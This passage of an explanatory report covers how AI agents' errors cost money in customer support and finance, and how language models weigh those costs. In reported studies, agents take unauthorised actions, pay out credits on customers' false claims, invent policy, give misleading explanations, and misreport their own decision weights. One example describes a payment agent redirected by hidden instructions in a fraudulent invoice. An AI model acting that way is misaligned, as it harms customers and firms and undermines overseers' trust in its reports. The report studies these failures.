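Bachar and colleagues report that this reduced the expected cost from $132 to $38, compared with $127 for never asking a person. They overstate the saving because their formula credits each caught error twice, once by leaving it out of the losses and again by subtracting its cost. The table counts each error once and uses the cost of one wrong decision as the unit.

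| | Errors missed | Reviews | Total cost | Share of reviews that caught an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 150 | 0 | 150 | – |
| Older rule | 33 | 331 | 245 | 35% |
| New rule | 45 | 148 | 140 | 71% |

The new rule still costs much less than the older one, but only 7% less than having no reviewers. The older rule costs 63% more than having no reviewers, because most of the decisions it sent for review were already right. By the same calculation, the new rule reached the break-even share of 64% for only two of the seven models tested on this dataset.

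These results depend heavily on how harmful an error is. The older rule's 183 extra reviews caught 12 more errors, so they would be worthwhile if one error were worse than having to do about 15 more reviews. That is unlikely for a misjudged post but quite possible for a wrongly cancelled account. The study also treated all errors as equally harmful, which a support desk that handles both small refunds and account closures cannot do.

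### How reliably agents follow policy

How much these mistakes matter depends on how often agents get policy wrong. The most widely used test of this is τ-bench. A language model plays a customer with a hidden goal, and the agent has tools and a written policy on things like refunds and bookings. *τ³-Bench*, from Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, describes the latest version, which corrects many faulty airline and retail tasks and adds banking and voice calls. Software grades most of the work by checking whether the agent made the right changes to the simulated firm's database.

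Leading models now routinely complete more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first try, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. The banking tasks are harder because the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. When Sierra released the banking tasks in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% on the first try. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. In Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the same test, Qwen3.8 Max now leads at 51.3%, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind.

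A support desk will face the same kind of request many times, so τ-bench also measures how often an agent completes a task on every one of several attempts. GPT-5.5 completed 20.6% of the banking tasks on all four attempts. If it had the same 37.4% chance of success on every task, the figure would be only about 2%. It must therefore complete some tasks dependably and fail others nearly every time. A bank could find out which requests the agent handles dependably by running each one repeatedly before letting it handle any of them alone.

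Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) gave models exactly the documents they needed, but the best one, Claude Opus 4.5, completed only 39.7% of the tasks on a single attempt and 26.8% on all four attempts. In one task, the agent files a dispute over a card payment and the system replies that the dispute is under review. The customer then claims that the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the credits, and many agents paid them without checking the claim. In another task, the customer asks to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer gave them, so the bank rejected the increase.

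Sierra also found agents that completed the right actions and then took others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. Voice agents tend to do too little instead. On realistic phone calls they completed 26–38% of tasks, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before they reply. They often failed because they misheard a letter in a name or email address and then could not verify the caller or help with anything else.

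Mistakes in calls that change something affect the score most. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that each departure from the correct number of such calls reduced the odds of success by 55–92% on airline tasks and 87–96% on retail tasks. An extra or missing lookup reduced the odds by less than 10%. The grading method partly guarantees this result because it defines success by the final state of the database.

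For the same reason, we can learn little from a good score about what the agent told the customer. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ-bench* notes that an agent can pass after giving a misleading explanation, or after changing a record before the customer agreed. An agent that invented a policy, as Cursor's did, might not lose any points. The benchmark's second version, which researchers have also used to test a veto on irreversible actions, has the same weakness.

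Two studies therefore checked the conversations for breaches. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times each on 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which an earlier audit had found errors. Another language model checked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and customers who persuaded the agent to bypass the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach for every model. On the group's leaderboard, Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the top three agents followed all of these rules in 97–99% of conversations, and the weakest did so in 67%.

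*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) found far more breaches in two small models. On the airline and retail tasks, GLM-4.7-Flash broke the policy at least once in 123 of 164 conversations, and Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in 151 of 163. The labels agreed with a human check in 27 of 30 cases. A firm that switches to a small model to save money on computing may therefore lose much more money to mistakes.

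### A million conversations a year

An agent that follows policy in 99% of conversations would still breach it 10,000 times a year if it handled a million conversations, or about 27 times a day. At 97%, it would commit 30,000 breaches a year. The true figure for a live support desk could be lower, because benchmark tasks are harder than most customer requests, or higher, because some real customers will try repeatedly to trick the agent.

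The tests are also too small to measure the breach rate precisely. Twenty-six tasks with five attempts each make 130 conversations, so a score of 99% means a breach in about one of them. Even if the true rate were 3.6%, a test of that size would show one breach or none about one time in twenty. A firm that expects 10,000 breaches a year based on the 99% score could therefore have 36,000.

The cost of a given breach rate depends on which actions the breaches involve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million conversations include 100,000 refunds and 20,000 account cancellations, and that the agent gets 1% of each wrong. An undeserved refund costs $30, a wrong cancellation costs $2,000, and reviewing an action costs $6 and always catches a mistake.

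| | Wrong actions a year | Loss without review | Cost of reviewing every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 1,000 | $30,000 | $600,000 |
| Cancellations | 200 | $400,000 | $120,000 |

The firm should let the agent issue refunds on its own and have a person check every cancellation, even though the agent makes five times as many mistakes with refunds.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but the repeated attempts on the banking tasks suggest that they often aren't. A 1% breach rate may come from one question that the agent always gets wrong. Ten thousand customers could then have the same false promise in writing, each with a claim like Moffatt's. One complaint would be enough to reveal the error if whoever reads it checks what the agent has told other customers.

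## Which mistakes cost most in finance?

Most mistakes in finance are easy to price because they involve a sum of money. How much of it can be recovered depends on the payment system used and on what the law lets the payer claim back. The table shows both errors for five jobs that banks and investors give to software.

| Job | Wrong action | Missed action | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking suspected fraud | It blocks an honest payment | It lets a fraud through | The customer and the shop for a wrong block; the customer, the bank or the shop for a fraud |
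| Sorting money-laundering alerts | It reports or cuts off an honest customer | It closes an alert about real laundering | The customer for a wrong report; the public, and the bank if a regulator fines it, for a missed one |
| Deciding loans | It lends to someone who doesn't repay | It refuses someone who would have repaid | The lender and the indebted borrower for a bad loan; mostly the applicant for a wrong refusal |
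| Starting payments | It pays the wrong person or amount | It leaves a bill unpaid | The account holder or the bank for a wrong payment; the account holder and the payee for a missed one |
| Trading | It places an order it should not have placed | It fails to buy, sell or close a position | The trading firm or its clients |

### Why most fraud alarms are false

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its filter catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments. Because there are 999 honest payments for every fraud, the filter raises 999 false alarms and only 90 true ones, so about one alarm in twelve is right.

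This filter is less accurate than having no filter. It gets 1,009 payments wrong, while a bank that blocked nothing would get 100 wrong. The result changes when each error is given a dollar cost. The table uses the invented costs from the earlier card-payment example: $400 for a missed fraud, $15 for blocking an honest payment and $6 for a review by an analyst who is always right.

| | Frauds missed | Honest payments blocked | Total cost |
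|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 0 | $40,000 |
| Block every flagged payment | 10 | 999 | $18,985 |
| Review every flagged payment | 10 | 0 | $10,534 |

Blocking is worthwhile if a missed fraud costs more than about 11 times as much as a wrong block. But if only 10 of the 100,000 payments were frauds, the same filter would raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Blocking would then cost about $15,400 and reviewing about $6,450, compared with $4,000 for doing nothing. So a bank can't judge a filter by its error rates without knowing how common fraud is among its payments.

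Published figures cover missed fraud much better than legitimate payments blocked by mistake. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, counted £450.7 million lost in 2024 to authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks customers into sending the money themselves. The large totals quoted for wrongly declined purchases come mostly from companies that sell fraud filters, and they depend on guesses about what shoppers would otherwise have bought. *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2018) provides a rare scholarly estimate. On 1.85 million card transactions from a large bank, the researchers' model cut false alarms by 54%, which they valued at €190,000, or about ten cents per transaction.

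### Getting the money back

A bank can release an honest payment that its fraud filter blocked, often within minutes of the customer's call, but the money from a fraud that the filter missed may be unrecoverable before anyone looks at it. Failing to block a payment can therefore be the irreversible error.

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits a customer's loss from a stolen card to $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and to $500 if she takes longer. If she also leaves an unauthorized transfer on her statement unreported for more than 60 days, she can lose whatever the thief takes from then until she reports it, provided the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented that loss. Carelessness with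 the card doesn't affect her liability, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation bases solely on how promptly she reports.

According to *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025), the bank then has 10 business days to investigate, or usually 45 calendar days if it credits her with the disputed money in the meantime. If it can't prove that she authorised the transfer, it must treat the transfer as unauthorised.

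Regulation Z, a separate rule for credit cards, gives the customer 60 days from the statement to dispute a charge in writing. The card networks also offer chargebacks, in which the customer's bank takes the payment back from the shop's bank and the shop can contest it. Chargebacks work for goods that never arrived or were not as described, but they may not help a customer whose agent bought a poor product that matched its description. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, reports that Visa's public list of dispute reasons has no entry for that case.

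*The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services* (Benton, 2025) lists the two US instant payment systems, FedNow and RTP, as irrevocable. Each carries payments of up to $10 million. If a thief sends such a payment from a customer's account, the bank must refund the customer but has no right to recover the money from the system, so the bank bears the loss.

The amount a bank can recover after fraud affects how readily it should block a payment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudster takes $1,000, and the bank can recover $600 through a chargeback if the payment was made by card but nothing if it was an instant payment. If a wrong block costs $15, the bank should block a card payment when the probability of fraud reaches 3.6% and an instant payment when it reaches 1.5%.

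The receiving bank can stop a FedNow payment only before accepting it, because eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* requires the bank to pay the recipient immediately after acceptance. If the bank has reasonable cause to believe that the recipient isn't entitled to the money, it can request more time before it accepts.

Regulation E generally doesn't help customers who were tricked into sending money themselves, because it defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone else started. But the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* count a transfer as unauthorised if a thief made it with stolen login details.

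British law goes further and, since October 2024, has required banks to reimburse most victims of APP fraud, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The rule covers consumers, charities and very small businesses. Banks can also delay a payment by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect APP fraud and need time to contact the customer, according to HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026). During the delay, a person can make the decision that a filter would otherwise make in under a second.

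A wrongly delayed payment can still do lasting harm, for instance if a house purchase falls through because the deposit arrived late. When the Treasury announced the delay rule, it said banks would have to compensate customers for interest and late fees, which would cover the charges on a missed credit card bill but not the loss of a house.

### Money-laundering alerts

Banks must also watch for money laundering, in which criminals move money through accounts to hide where it came from. Software flags unusual activity, and an analyst either closes the alert or sends the authorities a suspicious activity report. An agent could sort these alerts, but the base rates are even less favourable than they first appear.

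The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, surveyed 19 of them for its 2018 report *Getting to Effectiveness*. In 2017, those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. An agent that closed every alert would therefore agree with the analysts about 96% of the time without spotting any laundering. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement. However, a report that nobody follows up isn't necessarily wrong, and the group has an interest in showing that the system is wasteful.

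The costs are also hard to estimate. The US Government Accountability Office found that complying with the anti-money-laundering law cost 11 banks between about $14,000 and $21 million each in 2018, but those figures cover whole compliance programmes. The best-known estimates of industry spending come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software.

Failing to catch money laundering can be very expensive for a bank. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. Its automated system had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years, and three laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The penalty was for a defective programme, so it can't be converted into a price per missed alert, but it explains why a bank would rather file too many reports than too few.

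That caution harms customers. US law forbids the bank to tell customers that it has reported them, so an honest customer has no chance to explain. In Britain, a bank that suspects it is about to handle criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to go ahead. The agency has seven working days to reply, and if it refuses, the money can stay frozen for another 31 days.

A bank may also decide to close the account. HM Treasury notes that British payment firms must now give 90 days' notice and a clear explanation. But the rule has exceptions, so a customer wrongly suspected of a crime may get neither.

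### Loans

A lender loses far more on a loan that goes bad than it earns on one that is repaid. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a $10,000 loan earns the lender $900 if the borrower repays and costs it $6,000 if the borrower defaults. The lender should then approve an applicant only if the probability of repayment is at least 6,000/6,900, or about 87%. If 1,000 applicants each have an 85% chance of repaying, it should refuse them all, although about 850 of them would have repaid.

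In *German Credit Data*, a set of 1,000 loan cases that Hans Hofmann donated to researchers in 1994, lending to a bad risk costs five times as much as refusing a good one. At that ratio, lending is worthwhile only if the applicant is at least 83% likely to be a good risk.

These thresholds leave out what a refusal costs the applicant. If each good applicant refused in the invented example loses $600 by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate, a wrong refusal costs $1,500 in total and the threshold drops to 80%. The lender should then approve all 1,000. A full calculation would also include the harm a default does to the borrower, which would push the threshold back up.

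Lenders have good data on only one of the two errors. The US Federal Reserve publishes the share of loans that banks write off each quarter. Nobody can publish a matching figure for good applicants whom banks refused, because those people never got the chance to repay. An agent trained on past loans has the same gap, and it could keep refusing a group of reliable borrowers for years without anyone noticing.

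The only direct way to find out whether refusing a loan was a mistake is to lend to some of the people the system would refuse. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2010) arranged for a South African lender to reconsider a random selection of applicants it had narrowly rejected. The extra loans left the borrowers better off on a wide range of measures, and the results suggest that the loans were also profitable. The result comes from one lender of small, expensive loans and applies only to applicants close to approval.

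Wrongly refusing a loan is usually easier to reverse than wrongly approving one. The lender can approve a rejected applicant a week later, though the car or house they wanted may have been sold by then. After paying out a loan, the lender can only try to collect the money. US law lets borrowers cancel some loans secured on their homes within three business days, but it doesn't give that right to a lender whose agent approved the wrong person.

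### Payments that an agent starts

When an agent pays bills, a wrong payment is usually harder to undo than a missed one. The agent can pay a missed bill the next day, perhaps with a late fee, but it may never recover money it sent to the wrong account.

In February 2026 Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, tried to make a small donation to a stranger on social media. According to BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026), the donation should have been 52,439 LOBSTAR, the token the agent held, worth 4 SOL or about $310. The agent sent 52.4 million tokens, about a thousand times too many. Its creator, Nik Pash, attributed the mistake to a crash that wiped the agent's record of the conversation, after which the agent was wrong about its own balance.

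Accounts of the loss vary widely. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts it at $441,000. BlockEden.xyz values the tokens at $250,000 to $450,000 on paper but says selling them raised only about $40,000, because there were few buyers. The owner could not have sold them at the paper price either, so the higher figures overstate the loss. No bank or court could reverse the transfer, but a cap of, say, $1,000 per payment would have prevented it.

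When an agent loses ordinary money, the main uncertainty is who bears the loss. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the British security think tank RUSI on 2 December 2026, gives the example of a small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster.

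The business could seek a refund under two rules, but neither clearly applies. Banks must refund unauthorised payments, but the owner gave the agent permission to pay invoices, so the bank can argue that this payment was authorised. Banks must also reimburse APP fraud, but the rules define it as deceiving a consumer, and here the fraudster deceived software. Similarly, the law firm Pinsent Masons says that a customer who lets an agent spend £100 a month hasn't approved any particular purchase, so it is unclear which purchases would count as unauthorised.

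Credit cards may also protect British shoppers less when an agent buys for them. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act lets shoppers claim against the card company when a seller breaks its contract. The consumer group Which? warns that card companies may deny such claims because an agent stood between the buyer and the seller.

The British government has not yet settled these points. HM Treasury's consultation of 14 July 2026 acknowledged that the payment regulations predate AI and asked whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability need updating for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026). Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* notes that the government's plan for AI in finance lists uncertainty over liability as a material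 barrier to adoption.

PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported in October that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British finance, plans a framework covering agents' identity, their delegated authority and who is accountable for them. The FCA published its expectations in November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, firms should consider whether to accept payments from customers' agents at all and what liabilities they would take on. Regulated firms also remain responsible for the AI systems they use, including those they buy.

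In the United States, how much a mistaken transfer costs a customer may depend on whose agent made it. If a bank's own agent sends the wrong amount from a customer's account, the bank must correct the mistake once the customer reports it, because Regulation E counts an "incorrect" transfer as an error. The customer is in a weaker position if her own agent makes the mistake. Under the regulation's official commentary, if an account holder gives another person, such as a relative, access to her account and that person spends more than she allowed, she is fully liable until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

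The same reasoning may not apply to software. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A court could treat the agent's transfers as the customer's own or as those of the company that runs the agent, and either way the customer might have no right to a refund. The agent can't pay for the mistake itself, because US law doesn't hold software responsible, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out.

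Disputes will also depend on evidence. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Google has a protocol that records what information each party to a purchase received. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains that such records help establish what happened but don't recover the money for a purchase the customer never approved.

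Some companies and researchers are trying to arrange cover for agents' mistakes in advance. American Express launched purchase protection for agents in April 2026, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. Fortune (2026) describes a proposal to hold an agent's fee in escrow until someone has verified its work. If the job involves the customer's money, the agent's provider would also put up collateral, and an insurer could charge a premium and repay the customer if the agent failed. The premium would give banks and customers a market price for an agent's mistakes, which they now lack.

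### Trading

Trading software can lose money faster than people can work out what is wrong. The best-known case long predates language models. Knight Capital, one of the largest US stock brokers, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in its 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had updated the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. The update reused a switch that had turned on an old function, and on the eighth server the switch turned that function on again. The old function no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

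Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed those emails as alarms, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made the old function run on those servers too and increased the losses.

Knight could not simply cancel the trades. US exchanges can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price was too far from the market price. At the time, the minimum gap was 3–10% for a single stock, depending on the share price, and 30% for an event that affected more than 20 stocks. Only six of the 154 stocks qualified. The rules protect the people on the other side of the trade, who may already have sold the shares on. Under these rules, an agent that buys 10,000 shares instead of 1,000 at the market price has made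 a valid trade, and its owner has to sell the extra shares at whatever price they fetch.

The main protection therefore has to come before the trade. The SEC's market-access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to run automatic checks on every order before it reaches an exchange. The checks must reject orders that would exceed a customer's or the firm's preset credit or capital limit, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must control the checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

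The rule was already in force when Knight's program failed. The SEC found that the firm had no automatic limit on its total exposure linked to the account where the unwanted shares piled up. It fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

Limits also stop some good orders. The firm can send a blocked order again, but the price may have moved by then. In *The Implementation Shortfall* (1988), Perold measures this cost by comparing a real portfolio with an imaginary one in which every intended trade happens immediately and for free. If a fund wanted to buy 10,000 shares at $50 and a check delayed the order until the price was $50.20, the delay cost it $2,000. Blocking an order to close a losing position could cost much more, so a limit that is right for opening positions may be too strict for closing them.

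A limit also has to be tight enough to stop costly mistakes. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to the FCA, which later fined the bank, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order and let the other $189 billion through to a trading program. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest.

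## Do language models weigh the costs of their errors?

People set order limits like Citigroup's in advance. A language model could instead weigh the costs of errors case by case, using costs its operator has stated or its own judgment that closing an account is more serious than refunding a fee. Researchers have tested whether models do this, mostly by giving them questions with known answers and letting them either decide or hold back.

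### The point at which a model hands over

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how accurate a model has to be before it acts alone. They tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, on records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved an application, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

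Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a prediction, usually with a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The hint gave the model an outside figure for its accuracy, so the researchers could plot how often it escalated at each accuracy level. They fitted a straight line to the results and defined the model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalates half the time.

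The researchers stated no costs in these runs. The last column below uses the threshold formula to calculate the ratio of error cost to review cost at which the model's threshold would be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
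| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None fits |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if it were certain to be right. Some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose, so a single threshold describes their behavior only roughly. Still, thresholds differ widely between models, and neither model size nor family predicts the differences. If a bank replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions, its agent could act alone far more often.

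A model's confidence doesn't predict its threshold either. When the researchers left out the hint, the escalation rate showed the model's estimate of its own accuracy, which is how they found the overconfidence described earlier. Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if it were right 97% of the time, though no model's average accuracy was above 80%. It also had one of the two highest thresholds. A bank therefore has to measure both a model's confidence and its threshold.

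### Telling a model what a mistake costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. At that ratio, a model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often each model made the lower-cost choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
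| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The prompts in the first and third rows never mentioned the cost, so those results don't show that the models ignored it. The second row is more informative. Qwen hardly responded to the stated cost until it could also reason at length before choosing. When Qwen reasoned without a stated cost, it predicted more accurately but escalated less, so its choices were no better overall. Even at its best, GPT-5-mini made the higher-cost choice about one time in eight, although the prompt contained both numbers it needed. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others, so their figures are less precise.

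They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result was above 1. The trained model made almost no mistakes, even on the film ratings, which were not part of its training, and with errors costing from 2 to 50 times as much as a review.

The perfect score depends on the hint. When the researchers removed it, the model made up an accuracy figure, usually 75–85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. It then made the right choice about 84% of the time. That result overstates the model's ability, because at very high or very low cost ratios, an error of several points in the accuracy figure rarely changes the choice. At a ratio of four, where such an error can change the choice, the model was right only 48–68% of the time. The training taught it to apply a cost to a known accuracy,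 but a support agent deciding on a refund seldom has a reliable accuracy figure for that request.

### Choices that contradict the stated probability

A model that has to supply its own probability can err by making a choice that doesn't follow from that probability, or by changing the probability when told what is at stake. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues tested for both errors in six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. A firm might run such models on its own computers because it can't send its data elsewhere.

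The researchers turned records from 20 public datasets into short written cases. One describes a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses and asks how likely the student is to drop out. The researchers first asked a model for the probability five times, without mentioning a decision, and averaged the answers. Then, in a new conversation, they presented the same evidence with a choice and its costs. For the student, unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the right choice is to offer support if the probability of dropping out is above 9%.

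The experiment used five pairs of costs, with thresholds from 9% to 91%, and eight descriptions of the same choice, including as insurance, a bet, a trade and a plain ratio of costs. With 200 cases and two attempts at each version, each model received 16,000 prompts per prompting style.

When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they had just stated. The larger models did hardly any better. Instructions to reason step by step reduced the contradictions to 5–8% for three of the models, but the rate for the smaller models was still 15–50%.

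The models' probability estimates also changed when the costs were added. When the models answered directly, the change was 0.16 to 0.24 larger than random variation would explain. The estimates should have stayed the same because the evidence had not changed. This belief distortion matters because the decision threshold already accounts for the costs. If a model raises its estimate of fraud because missed fraud is expensive, and also applies a low threshold for the same reason, it counts the cost twice and blocks too many honest payments.

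Yamin and colleagues trained the models to keep their original probability and choose the action that follows from it. The training did not use the actual outcomes, so it could improve consistency but not accuracy. The shift in beliefs fell to between 0.02 and 0.12 for models trained to answer directly. Models trained to write out the calculation made the most consistent choices, and the three strongest contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases when the type of description was familiar.

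Trained models still had difficulty when the costs were described in unfamiliar ways. For example, models trained to answer directly contradicted themselves in 16–43% of choices presented as bets or trades when their training had included neither. Three of the models trained to write out the calculation did worse on unfamiliar descriptions than they had with step-by-step instructions and no training. New subject areas had little effect on whether choices followed from the probability, but they doubled or tripled the shift in the probability. A bank that trains a model on refunds should therefore test it again on account closures, even if it describes the costs the same way.

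### Noticing that a cost is missing

The same study replaced one or both costs in half of the problems with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one saying that the support takes about 45 minutes. The models had to say which cost was missing, if any, and choose only if both were there.

Before training, models that answered directly identified the situation correctly in 11–43% of problems. Always replying that nothing was missing would have scored 50%, so they also got some of the complete problems wrong. Step-by-step reasoning or a worked example helped the larger models, but none got above 87%. After training to answer directly, Gemma 4 E2B reached 85% and the other five models reached at least 93%, with Gemma 4 12B at 99.7%.

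The trained models then made poorer choices when both costs were present, and contradicted their stated probability in 12–27% of those cases. Using two models worked better, with one checking whether a cost was missing and passing complete problems to another trained only to decide. This arrangement was the most accurate for five of the six models, with 88–99% of problems handled correctly from start to finish.

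This ability would be useful in a support agent. If the agent were told what a wrong refund costs but not what a wrong refusal costs, it would ask for the missing cost instead of silently assuming one. But the researchers tested for two known costs in short, uniform problems. A firm's instructions may omit a cost that nobody thought of, such as harm to a third party, and this training gives no reason to expect a model to notice the omission.

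### Do larger models do better?

Two studies by largely the same researchers tested larger models on medical diagnosis. They used GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. Each model estimated the probability of illness in one conversation and, in another, chose whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer.

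Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether models' stated probabilities explained their choices. If a stated probability contains everything the model has gathered about the patient, adding the model's choice to it should not improve predictions of who is ill. It improved them in all 16 combinations of model and illness. Adding the choice reduced prediction error by only about 5–6% for the stronger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, but by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

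The study also tested whether choices moved steadily towards diagnosis as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, and only one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, clearly broke the pattern. So the larger models' stated probabilities are a usable but incomplete guide to what the models will do. According to the study, no such test can rule out that a model is deliberately misreporting its probability.

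In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated the error costs implied by language models' choices. For example, a model that diagnoses an illness whenever its probability is above 20% behaves as though missing the illness were four times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers found the costs that best fitted each model's choices, then asked the model which costs it was using.

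The models' answers described their behavior poorly. Every model overstated how heavily it weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. The table shows how many of each model's choices minimized error costs, based on the costs the model reported for the task and on the costs the researchers estimated.

| | Costs the model reported | Costs estimated from its choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
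| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |

The costs in the second column have an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same choices. Even so, a bank can't find out how its agent weighs errors by asking it.

Stating the costs in the prompt only partly helped. The models' implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5 with high reasoning most often came closest to the stated costs, but its implied costs still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings, compared with 25% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's implied costs moved the wrong way more often than any other model's.

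Several models deferred almost every case when given only the medical evidence, but decided more cases themselves when the prompt also contained a probability, whether the true one or their own earlier estimate. They acted as if they now assigned a higher cost to deferring. A bank that adds a fraud score to its agent's prompt may similarly make the agent less cautious. Including a probability also made the models' choices much more consistent. GPT-5 with high reasoning made choices that fitted a single set of costs every time when the prompt repeated its own earlier estimate.

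On this evidence, larger models are better at turning a probability and a set of costs into a consistent choice, but their choices still don't reliably reflect the stated costs. All four set-ups use models from 2025, so newer models may follow stated costs more closely.

### Answering when it would be better to refuse

Researchers can also test whether a model weighs the costs of its errors by giving it questions it can't answer. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate penalty for a wrong answer to each of its 15,000 questions. Half have an answer and come from 17 existing tests of subjects such as medicine, law and coding. The other half lack necessary information or rest on a false premise, so the right response is to refuse or ask for clarification.

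Language models set the error costs by comparing questions in groups of four. In each group, a model picked the questions where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it. Two models judged each of the 18,750 groups, and more models judged the group if those two disagreed. A statistical model then combined these choices into one scale, on which a question has twice the error cost if a wrong answer would do twice the harm. The median error cost is set at 2, compared with a gain of 1 for a correct answer, and the costs range from 0.07 to 105.

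A proper refusal also gains 1, and refusing a question that has an answer loses 2. If a question has an answer and a wrong one loses L, a model should answer when its probability of being right is at least (L − 2)/(1 + L). For a question about when evidence counts as hearsay, L is 4.77, so a model should answer if it is at least 48% confident.

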